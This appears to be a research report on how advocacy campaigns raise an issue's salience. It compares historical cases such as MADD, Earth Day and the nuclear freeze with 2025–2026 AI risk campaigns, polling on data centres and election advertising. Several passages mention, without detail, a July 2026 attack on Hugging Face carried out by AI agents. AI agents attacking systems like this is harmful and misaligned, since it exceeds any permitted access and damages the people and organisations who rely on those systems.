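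The politics of the time also helped MADD. Lerner says that its methods drew on civil rights, anti-war and feminist activism, while its message suited the Reagan era's enthusiasm for "wars" on drugs and crime and for the rights of crime victims. The Communication Initiative's summary of a sociological study contrasts the view of alcohol problems as medical and social with the emphasis on personal responsibility that prevailed in the 1980s. Laws that punish drunk drivers place little burden on anyone else, and few people would defend a drunk driver in public. A television film also boosted MADD, but it is hard to count as an outside event because it told the story of Lightner's own campaign.

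Citizens in Schenectady, New York, formed Remove Intoxicated Drivers in 1978, before MADD was founded. This reduces MADD's share of the credit but not the credit due to campaigning, because both groups did the same kind of work.

The drinking age is still 21, and alcohol-related deaths fell to 16,694 in 2004. MADD can't claim all of that decline, since cars became safer and drunk driving also declined in countries such as Australia. But in 1993 it returned to the news without waiting for a crash, by grading every state from A to D on its efforts against drunk driving. *MADD rates the states* (Russell, Voas and colleagues, 1995) reports that the publicity reached more than 60 million Americans and helped advance important state legislation.

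Drunk driving is the clearest example of campaigners raising the salience of an issue without a disaster. Cari Lightner's death was one of tens of thousands of similar deaths in those years, but hers led her mother to start an organisation.

### Pollution and the first Earth Day

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give most attention to. Only 17% picked air and water pollution, which came ninth. When Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, 53% picked pollution, three points behind crime, according to Resources for the Future, an environmental research organisation. Because people chose three items from a list, these figures aren't comparable with the 48% who named civil rights without prompting.

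The second poll came just after Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when 20 to 25 million Americans joined clean-ups, marches and lessons about the environment. *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) describes how it worked. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted to force the subject into national politics, and his first idea was a day of teaching at universities. His team chose a Wednesday with no major competing events, between the spring holidays and the end of the school year. A central committee sent information and materials on request, and each community decided what to do. About 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools took part. In Albion, Michigan, residents cleaned up a stretch of river that is still a park, and students crushed cans to sell as scrap.

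Earth Day gave separate complaints a common name. KQED (2014) quotes Denis Hayes, Earth Day's national organiser, saying that people who opposed freeways, logging or pesticides had not thought of themselves as having anything in common. *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, an extract from a history of the day, also describes the event as helping to create the movement rather than just displaying its strength. Such a movement can keep working on an issue after the public has moved on.

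But Earth Day can't have caused most of the rise from 17% to 53%. Gallup asked its question only twice in five years, so its two figures don't show when opinion changed. Other polls had recorded growing concern in 1969, and two accidents that year drew national attention to pollution. An oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January, and oily debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire in June. Nelson said he had the idea for Earth Day after visiting Santa Barbara, so the blowout helped to cause the campaign as well as the concern.

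Politicians also began acting before Earth Day. *Earth Day Thirty Years Later*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, notes that neither main candidate talked about the environment in the 1968 presidential campaign. Yet President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970 and outlined more environmental measures in his State of the Union address three weeks later. The Nixon Foundation says that 25% of Americans called the environment an important national issue in 1965 and that this figure had grown by 75% by the end of 1969. These figures are doubtful because their starting point doesn't match Gallup's 17%, but they also put much of the rise before Earth Day.

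*Earth Day What It Meant* (1980) lists twelve federal laws from the decade after Earth Day, including the Clean Air Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. It attributes the January 1970 law to the same public pressure that later produced Earth Day. Years of concern, two accidents and a well-organised day of action all seem to have contributed, though nobody can say how much each one did.

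Salience fell quickly afterwards, but support held up. When the pollster Louis Harris asked people to name the two or three biggest problems in their own words, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. But the share who considered air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and by 1977 only 11% thought the country was spending too much on the environment. Robert Cameron Mitchell, quoted in the National Research Council's *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996), makes the same distinction between salience and strength of opinion.

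The gap between public agreement and priority remained a generation later. In 2000, Gallup found that 83% of Americans agreed with the goals of the environmental movement, but the issue ranked well below crime, drugs and health care. A year later, the environment ranked 16th on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems, but first when people were asked about the problems of 25 years from now. Campaigns about a future danger can win broad agreement without making it a current priority.

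Hungerman and Moorthy argue that Earth Day itself had effects that lasted for decades. Like Wasow, they used rain, comparing communities that had unusually bad weather on 22 April 1970 with communities that had good weather. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in the wetter places were less supportive of environmental spending, especially those who had been under 20 in 1970. For that group, one standard deviation more rain was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of opposition.

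Their controls are good. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference, and rain on Earth Day was unrelated to community characteristics recorded in the 1970 census. But they also report that places with more rain on Earth Day had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies with congenital abnormalities 10 to 20 years later. It seems unlikely that rain on one day caused all of this, so it may have stood in for some other difference between places, as Mellon would expect. At best, the results show that a day of action can change local attitudes for a long time, which is a change in people's positions rather than in the issue's salience.

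### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign, which began in 1980, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI risk campaign, because it asked people to act against a catastrophe that had not happened. Jonathan Schell's best-seller *The Fate of the Earth*, which became a central text for the movement, argued that nuclear war could cause human extinction.

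By ordinary standards the nuclear freeze campaign was very successful. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an opinion piece by an anti-nuclear activist, says that nearly one million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, that a third of American voters had a freeze measure on their ballots that year, and that polls put support above 70%. The freeze won in eight states in November, according to Time. In December Congress held up money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) claims that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme before.

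The evidence that voters made the freeze a priority is much weaker. Six days before that election, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) described the economy as obviously the most talked-about issue, with the freeze also prominent. People could vote for a freeze measure and then choose a candidate based on jobs or prices, so the measures showed the public's position without penalizing politicians who ignored it.

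Some of the attention the campaign received was also due to President Reagan, who was expanding the nuclear arsenal and talking about the Soviet Union in alarming terms. This gave people a reason to worry whether or not anyone was organising. He also claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the campaign's sincere supporters. Time called a similar charge totally unsupported, but its poll found that 39% of Americans believed foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders.

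Publicity alone did not seem to increase fear of nuclear war. In late 1983 scientists warned that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and a television film, *The Day After*, showed a Soviet attack on Kansas. Powell concludes in a master's thesis that despite this enormous attention, nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public than before. People may already have been as worried as they were going to get. By 1984, according to *Public mood*, an article in Foreign Affairs, surveys showed that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war.

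In *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion*, a communication adviser to the nuclear freeze movement told Jones (1984) about people who feared nuclear war but were reluctant to get involved. Like the Minnesota truck driver who felt he could do nothing about AI, they may have avoided thinking about a danger that seemed beyond their control.

The freeze movement declined after the 1982 elections. In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence system that would shoot down Soviet missiles, which offered worried voters an alternative to the freeze, and in 1984 he won re-election easily. The American and Soviet governments never adopted the freeze. Some historians think the movement still helped make the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles possible by strengthening opposition to nuclear weapons. The effect of public pressure on those negotiations is hard to separate from that of the change of leadership in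 Moscow.

Nuclear weapons then dropped out of most people's thinking, although thousands of them remained. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), they ranked "exceptionally low on the public's list of concerns", even as the threat of a nuclear disaster was growing. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, argues that this indifference is not a passing whim and that disarmament advocates must understand its causes before they can change it. Advocates had kept working for three decades after the freeze without making the issue a priority again. Popular causes can fail this way on small subjects too, as the campaign over Indiana's townships did.

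### Britain in 2019

British concern about climate change rose in 2019 for several reasons at once. Pupils in Britain began striking from school over it in February. In April Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that demands much faster cuts in emissions, blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,000 people. Concern about the environment rose sharply in polls. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May. In June the government committed Britain by law to net zero emissions by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

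Work on the net zero law began before the protests, however. In October 2018 a UN panel of scientists reported on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming, and within days the government asked its official climate advisers for advice on a net zero target. Extinction Rebellion held its first protest at the end of that month. The advisers recommended the target on 2 May 2019, two weeks after the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during the London protests. The largest school strikes, which Hungerman and Moorthy say drew millions of students worldwide, took place in September, after the law had passed.

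The protests may have made it easier for ministers to accept the advice quickly, but the proposal was ready because officials had asked for it. This looks like what Kingdon called a policy window. The parties now disagree over the commitment. In 2025 the Conservatives, whose government passed the target, promised to repeal the act that contains it.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence supports campaigning as the cause of the rise in salience, not by how much each campaign achieved. Earth Day preceded more legislation than MADD did, but its share of the credit is harder to establish.

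| Case | What rose | Other explanations | What followed | Evidence for campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Civil rights, 1960–65 | From 5% to 48% as the most important problem | A president's speech, bills in Congress | Two major laws that lasted | Good, because protests came before headlines and speeches |
| 2. Drunk driving, 1980–84 | News coverage | Tough-on-crime politics, policymakers' own efforts | Many state laws, a drinking age of 21 | Fairly good, because deaths had not surged |
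| 3. Pollution, 1965–70 | From 17% to 53% on a pick-three list | An oil spill, a river fire, a president already acting | Twelve federal laws in ten years | Mixed, because much of the rise came before Earth Day |
| 4. Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Crowds and ballot votes, with little sign of priority | Reagan's arms build-up and speeches | A delay to one missile, no freeze | Weak for priority, stronger for getting on the ballot |
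| 5. Climate in Britain, 2019 | Concern about the environment | A UN report, official advice, a documentary | The net zero law | Weak, because everything came at once |
| 6. Nuclear disarmament since the freeze | Nothing lasting | – | – | None, because there was no rise to explain |

The order of the middle cases is debatable. Pollution belongs closer to drunk driving if the rainfall study of Earth Day is reliable, and the nuclear freeze belongs at the bottom if Reagan would have frightened people without the campaign.

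### What the successes had in common

The campaigns for civil rights and against drunk driving shared four features. Both had identifiable victims, such as Cari Lightner and the marchers whom police beat on television. Both made demands that anyone could understand, such as letting Black people vote or keeping drunk drivers off the road. Both had local groups that could organise in many places at once, and both won sympathetic coverage.

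The first Earth Day had local organisers and good press coverage but no single demand, and a movement still grew out of it. The nuclear freeze campaign had local groups, favourable polls and a very simple demand. But the war it sought to prevent hadn't happened, so reporters had no victims to interview. It also depended on Soviet agreement, so no American politician could deliver it alone the way a governor could sign a drunk-driving law.

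AI risk campaigns resemble the freeze on both points, at least when they talk about extinction and ask for an international halt. Campaigns about everyday harms can point to victims more easily.

Features that successful campaigns share may not be what made them succeed. Suppose that 100 campaigns try to raise the salience of an issue, and 60 of them have local chapters. If 10 campaigns succeed and 6 of those have chapters, a historian who studied only the successes would report that most of them relied on local organisation. But the success rate is 10% both with chapters (6 of 60) and without them (4 of 40), so chapters make no difference. Finding this out requires counting the 90 failures, which historians rarely write about.

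The closest thing to a count of failed campaigns comes from recent American protests. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) uses a database of nearly all protests in the country to identify 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects that included gun control, immigration, the environment and race. It compares Twitter posts, Google searches and frequent surveys before and after each movement began, and between areas with more and less protest. The protests generated a lot of online activity but, with one exception, had almost no effect on political attitudes or votes. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects. A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also examines which policies politicians proposed and adopted.

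The study measured opinions and votes more directly than priorities, so it can't rule out that some of the movements raised the salience of their issues. Most of the movements were also short, while the civil rights movement had organised for years before 1963 and MADD kept its chapters going between news stories. But a burst of online activity with little change in attitudes also fits the newspaper experiment by King and his colleagues, in which coordinated articles got people posting for less than a week.

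Gethin and Pons found that only one of 14 movements clearly moved opinion: the wave of protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. The protests changed views on racial discrimination and increased votes for the Democrats. They grew out of an event with an identifiable victim, and millions of people had watched a video of his death.

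## What raised the salience of AI in 2025 and 2026?

Data centres, electricity bills and fear for jobs did most to raise the salience of AI in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and AI risk campaigns contributed little. By the strictest measure, salience hardly rose. Gallup's technology category, where answers about AI most likely fall, was under 0.5% in November 2025 and 1% in September 2026, a difference that could be chance. But worry about AI grew, opposition to data centres grew much faster, and candidates began to spend heavily on advertisements about them.

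### Where things stood in 2025

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Unprompted, they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, according to *From catastrophic to concrete*. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the results, claimed that concern was close to breaking into the mainstream. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, was more cautious that summer. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), one of its staff described complaints about AI as fragmented and the protests as small and local.

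Internet searches are a clue to what was drawing attention, though they show curiosity more than priority. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the best-known warnings of 2023, which included an open letter calling for a pause and a statement by leading scientists and company heads that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. His family's story raised search interest after years of expert warnings had not.

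Worry about AI was growing slowly. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years. The increase was 13 points among voters under 30.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres grew much faster. When the research service Heatmap Pro first asked, 43% of Americans would have supported one near their home and 42% would have opposed it. Nine months later, 71% were opposed and 55% were strongly opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a poll of 2,702 voters in early April, reports a similar trend.

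The most telling evidence comes from two surveys in which University of Pennsylvania researchers asked the same questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers another 1,320, interviewed between 16 June and 19 July.

| Share of American adults who | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
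|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21% | 14% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |

With samples of this size, changes of less than about five points cannot be distinguished from sampling error. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points. Views of AI in general and demand for regulation did not measurably change.

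The measured level of opposition to data centres depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 70% in March, while Annenberg found 49% in the same weeks. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed data centres, but almost all of Gallup's respondents took a side. Comparing Annenberg's spring figure with Gallup's would suggest a 21-point jump within days, a problem avoided by comparing Annenberg's spring and summer figures with each other.

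The salience of AI rose partly because developers had proposed so many new data centres. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania had 16 data centres in operation and 273 planned, and Ohio had 80 in operation and 140 planned, according to the market research firm Cleanview. Most existing data centres are in urban areas, but companies plan to build most of the new ones in rural areas, so many Americans were facing a proposal for the first time.

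Electricity bills also raised the salience of AI. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites a June poll in which 77% were concerned that data centres would raise electricity costs. In a July AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* attributes much of the increase to Democrats. A majority of those polled were also extremely or very concerned about data centres' effect on local electricity prices or water supplies. Only about 3 in 10 Americans were that concerned about meat production or air travel, industries whose environmental harms people have heard about for decades.

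### Is it about the buildings or about AI?

Some pollsters think people oppose data centres because they dislike AI. Seb Wride of Public First, a polling firm unconnected to the super PAC network of the same name, told Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) that the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general". Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies, found that only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) drew the same conclusion. Milltown's clients might well prefer to hear that the buildings themselves are not the problem, and plans for a new data centre can alarm people who live far from a finished one.

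CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives better evidence for this view. In its exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

Annenberg's results suggest otherwise. If growing dislike of AI had caused the 12-point rise, general views of AI should have become more negative too. Experience with AI also doesn't seem to affect opposition to local data centres, which was 64% among people who had not used AI in the past month and 60% among the heaviest users. These groups differed much more in their general views of AI, with 54% of non-users and 29% of the heaviest users expecting it to harm the country.

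Both findings can be true. Suppose that 40% of a county's residents already expect AI to do harm but rarely think about it. A developer then proposes a data centre, the local paper prints an estimate of its effect on electricity bills, and those residents object, along with some neighbours who have no view on AI. A pollster would find that people who dislike AI are more likely to oppose the data centre, and that opinion of AI had not changed. On this account, the proposals gave people who already disliked AI something specific to oppose.

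General views of AI may also have stayed level because growing use offset a rise in alarm. The share of voters who use AI at least monthly rose six points in the second half of 2025, according to Fox News, and people who use it more are less negative about it. This explanation assumes that using AI improves people's opinion of it.

### Jobs, break-ins and calls to slow down

Fear of losing work also rose. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Technology companies had cut over 100,000 jobs by June, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). Not all of those cuts were due to AI, but they could make workers feel less safe whatever the cause.

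Job fears may still do little to make AI a political priority. In focus groups for *From catastrophic to concrete*, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Such a worker can worry every day and still not mention AI when a pollster asks about the country's problems.

Nobody has cleanly measured how the summer's break-ins affected opinion. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, so its flat results are almost no evidence of how people reacted. Gallup's technology category was still at only 1% in September and had not jumped as guns did after the Parkland shooting. The attack fit much of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden and suggested that worse could follow. But it injured nobody, and people needed some technical knowledge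 to see why it was alarming.

Anthropic argued in 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace itself. Warnings from a company that profits from AI are more surprising than those from a campaign group, and reporters covered Anthropic's widely. Its warnings came in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the White House accord, so a poll taken afterwards could not separate their effects.

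### Election advertising

NPR analysed records from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, and counted a handful of mentions of data centres in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. By August, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres in races for governor, the House and the Senate.

Spending rose another 61% in September, according to a different tracking firm, Sensor Tower, cited in Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026). Three groups, supporting Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Byron Donalds in Florida, accounted for two-thirds of the total. AdImpact's figure for the general election had reached $173 million by the end of October, Otterbein and Thompson reported, and over half went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.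 More than $4 million went to a single state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs. The $173 million is still only about 1.5% of the $11.6 billion AdImpact expected the whole election cycle to cost.

Nearly all the advertisements were hostile to data centres. Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million when it announced a campaign to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Two months later, AdImpact could not identify any commercial that made an openly positive case for data centres.

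Spending by AI super PACs probably did little to raise the salience of AI, because most of their ads did not mention it. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the first advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas, which referred only to "promoting American technology investment".

The table sets the main events beside surveys and counts from about the same time.

| When | What happened | What a survey or count showed | Source of the figure |
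|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reports of suicides after chatbot conversations | Searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero | *From catastrophic to concrete* |
| December 2025 | First advertisements from Leading the Future | 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI | Fox News |
| March 2026 | Few data-centre advertisements so far | 70% opposed a local AI data centre | Gallup |
| June 2026 | Candidates mentioned data centres 62 times in advertisements | 77% concerned about electricity costs | NPR |
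| July 2026 | AI agents attacked Hugging Face | 61% opposed local data centres, up from 49% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| August 2026 | About 164 mentions in advertisements | 1% named technology as the top problem | Gallup |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation, Amodei's appeal, White House accord | 27% of workers feared obsolescence, up from 20% | Saad |
| October 2026 | Data-centre advertising reached $173 million | Under 1% called AI and data centres their most important issue | New York Times/Siena |

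Opposition to data centres came before most of the advertising, so the advertisements can't have created it. Politicians seem to have followed voters. Shapiro declared in 2025 that Pennsylvania was "all in on AI". But in August 2026 he imposed new restrictions on data centres after his Republican opponent accused him of welcoming developers too warmly, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). By that summer New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

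Advertising may still have made the issue matter more to people who were already opposed. A voter who dislikes a proposed data centre has no reason to vote on it until she knows that the candidates differ. This could help explain why more than half of voters in the November exit poll called data centres at least a major factor in their vote. A good test would compare voters' priorities before and after the advertising in the four states that received most of the money and in similar states that received little. CBS News found majorities against local data centres nationally and in every Senate battleground, but that result shows people's position, which had formed earlier, rather than how much the issue mattered to them.

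### Can a message raise priority?

A message can make people more worried about AI (concern), move AI up their list of national problems (priority), or make them more willing to sign a petition or write to a politician (willingness to act). Campaigners often treat a gain in one of these as a gain in all three.

In a British experiment, participants read a newspaper article about disruptive climate protests. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that they became more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems, but their concern about climate change and their intention to act did not measurably change. The write-up gives the increase as 13% on a baseline of 13%, which could mean a rise to 26% or to about 15%.

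The American test by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State came closer to measuring willingness to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the groups asked 1,063 people which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst.

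Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons scored modestly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show whether any of them works. If a charity tested six fundraising letters that would each raise between £5 and £10, people choosing the best and worst would put the £5 letter last, although sending it would raise more than sending nothing. The actual test had no group that saw no message, and participants did not sign or write anything. With only three messages per theme, a single odd sentence about an AI therapist dragged down the mental health average, and a weak line about extinction could have done the same.

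Social Change Lab's 2026 trial came closer to answering the question. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of eleven harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The group registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. It had first sought funding for a smaller study of about 1,600 people across Britain and the US, described in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

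Environmental damage mobilised people most, scoring 100 on the trial's index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven harms. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but it is unclear from this total how many would have signed without reading anything. With around 315 readers for each harm, small gaps between neighbouring scores could easily be chance, though the gap between 100 and 14 is probably too large for that.

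In the trial, job loss was the first harm people raised unprompted, but it was comparatively weak at getting them to act. Willingness to act was higher among people who felt angry, but not among those who felt anxious. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* likewise reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the subject most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

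Extinction was the weakest theme in both AI experiments, but their results on jobs differed. The experiments took place in different countries and used different tasks, with people choosing between short messages in one and reading about one harm at length in the other. The American groups also did not test the environment, which was the strongest theme in Britain. Their test took place before opposition to data centres had grown so much.

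| Study | Effect on concern | Effect on priority | Effect on willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American message test, 2025 | Not measured | Not measured | Jobs and children ranked highest, extinction lowest |
| Social Change Lab trial, Britain, 2026 | Warfare raised concern about extinction most | No result reported | Environment highest, extinction lowest |
| Climate protest articles, Britain | No measurable change | Increased | No measurable change |

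Neither AI experiment shows that a message can make anyone rank AI higher among the country's problems. The climate trial suggests that news coverage can do this for an issue people already know well, at least for a short time.

### The case for leading with extinction

Groups that lead with extinction can defend that choice against these results. ControlAI mostly speaks to legislators, who were not the people tested. A campaign also needs people to ask for the right thing, and environmental damage, the harm that mobilised people most in the British trial, is among the furthest from the dangers these groups want governments to prevent.

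Talking about extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that warnings about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

The nuclear freeze movement also suggests that people can be mobilized by a catastrophe that has not happened, since millions marched and voted over the threat of nuclear war. *From catastrophic to concrete* responds that the public of 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many people remembered the bombing of European cities, while AI has no such precedent. This is reasonable, though it implies that extinction messages might work better after a serious accident.

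Campaigners have repeated Seismic's finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which would count against the extinction-first groups if it were right. But a November 2025 paper co-written by Seismic staff cites Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey, and describes concern as holding steady at around 60%. The lower figure may come from a differently worded question. Without evidence that the same question was asked twice, there is no good reason to believe that concern fell. The steady 60% also shows no gain from two years of warnings.

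These replies are good reasons not to drop extinction altogether, but they don't show that mentioning it raises the salience of AI among voters. A compromise may work better. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to the attack on Hugging Face, then to catastrophe, and ends with specific rules such as government testing and a way to switch a model off. The firm reports that this story worked with men and women of both ideologies. The Hugging Face attack is useful in the middle because it is a real event that resembles the danger the campaigns describe. Finding out whether listeners remember the last part, or only the part about their jobs, would require a follow-up weeks later.

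### How much credit the campaigns can take

Residents and local groups did much to make data centres a public issue by packing hearings, opposing permits and complaining about noise and bills. Most of this campaigning was not about AI risk, and few of the campaigners asked for limits on the most advanced systems.

AI risk campaigns were small by comparison. PauseAI helped organise a march through London in February 2026 that drew around 300 people. In July Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports safety rules, reported nearly $400,000, while the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future held about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First had far more money than Guardrails Alliance but spent little of it telling voters about AI.

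Annenberg's surveys give a rough upper limit on the campaigns' effect in the first half of 2026. The share of adults who wanted more regulation rose by 3 points, give or take about 5, so the true rise was probably no more than about 8. That rise reflects every influence on opinion, including the news, the layoffs and the data centres, so the campaigns probably contributed a point or two at most, and possibly nothing. They could have had a larger effect if something else, such as the spread of useful AI tools, was pushing opinion the other way, but nobody has evidence of this.

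AI also worried people in countries with no midterm elections. Public First polled 15 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Vietnam, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry as a concern. AI risk campaigns are tiny or absent in many of these places, so the spread of the technology and the news about it are a simpler explanation for worry on that scale.

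The campaigns more plausibly raised the salience of AI among a narrower group, the legislators whom ControlAI briefed. Campaigners also had an explanation and a list of demands ready when the agents attacked Hugging Face, as seismologists did after earthquakes. No one has compared coverage of the attack with coverage of a similar incident that campaigners ignored, so it is unknown how much their preparation changed the coverage.

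The campaigns have almost no evidence on whether they have changed the priority people give to AI. They could get some cheaply by adding Gallup's open-ended question to the end of the next message trial and asking the same people again a month later.

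## Which party gains when AI becomes salient?

Democrats probably gained a little from the attention to AI in 2026, mostly because of data centres. But neither party had a reputation for handling AI well, and the midterm results don't show that the issue changed many votes. Which party gains matters to campaigns because politicians tend to raise an issue only when they expect it to help them.

### How a party comes to own an issue

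*Issue ownership* is a party's lasting reputation as the one that cares most about an issue or handles it best. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie, in *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (1983), studied 23 democracies and argued that parties seldom debate the same subject directly. Each party talks up the subjects that favour it and says little about the rest. If voters trust one party on schools and its rival on roads, the first party will talk about schools and hope that roads don't come up.

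John Petrocik applied the idea to the United States in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996). He argued that campaigns win votes mainly by changing which problems people have in mind when they vote, and much less by changing their opinions. Parties earn ownership of an issue through years of attention to it, often because their own supporters care about it. Petrocik argued that a party can also own an issue temporarily. When prices soar or a war goes badly, voters blame the president's party and turn to the other one, whatever its record on the issue. His case study was the 1980 election, in which Ronald Reagan beat a president whom many voters blamed for inflation.

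Pollsters usually measure issue ownership by asking which party would handle a problem better, as Gallup has since 1945. Stefaan Walgrave, Jonas Lefevere and Anke Tresch pointed out in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (2012) that this question measures whether voters think a party is competent on an issue, but not whether they link the party with it (associative ownership). Voters may immediately think of a green party when somebody mentions pollution and still doubt that it could run an environment ministry.

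Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) compares Americans' views of the parties over several decades with what the parties did in office, to find out how parties earn their reputations. Parties spent more money and passed more laws on the issues they owned, but they did not get better results on those issues or take more popular positions. Egan also found that parties pay less attention to public opinion on the issues they own, because their activists and donors want more than the average voter does.

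If Egan is right, a party would need to spend years on AI bills, hearings and budgets to own AI as an issue. Adopting a popular slogan in an election year wouldn't be enough.

### What ownership means for a campaign

The Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults in July 2026 which party they agreed with on twelve issues. On the environment and climate, 44% agreed with the Democrats and 30% with the Republicans. On crime, 43% agreed with the Republicans and 29% with the Democrats. On AI, 23% agreed with one party and 22% with the other, while 51% agreed with neither, a far larger share than on any other issue.

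Suppose an advertisement makes 100 more people base their vote on one issue, and they divide the way Pew's respondents did. The Democrats come out 14 votes ahead if the issue is the environment, and the Republicans come out 14 votes ahead if it is crime. If it is AI, the Republicans come out one vote ahead, and 51 people still have no reason to prefer either party. The real gains would be smaller, since most people who agree with a party on an issue already vote for it, but a party's strategist would still spend the money on crime or the environment.

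Politicians of either party can therefore take up an unowned issue without helping the other side, which is how a Democrat in California and a Republican in Utah both came to sponsor AI safety bills. But neither party's leaders have much reason to spend time on such an issue, so it tends to stay low on the agenda. The 51 undecided people are an opportunity only for a party that thinks it can win them over.

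When a party owns an issue, its leaders raise it unprompted, make time for bills on it and pay for advertisements about it. The other party comes to oppose it, because its politicians learn that attention to the issue loses them votes and its supporters learn to distrust it.

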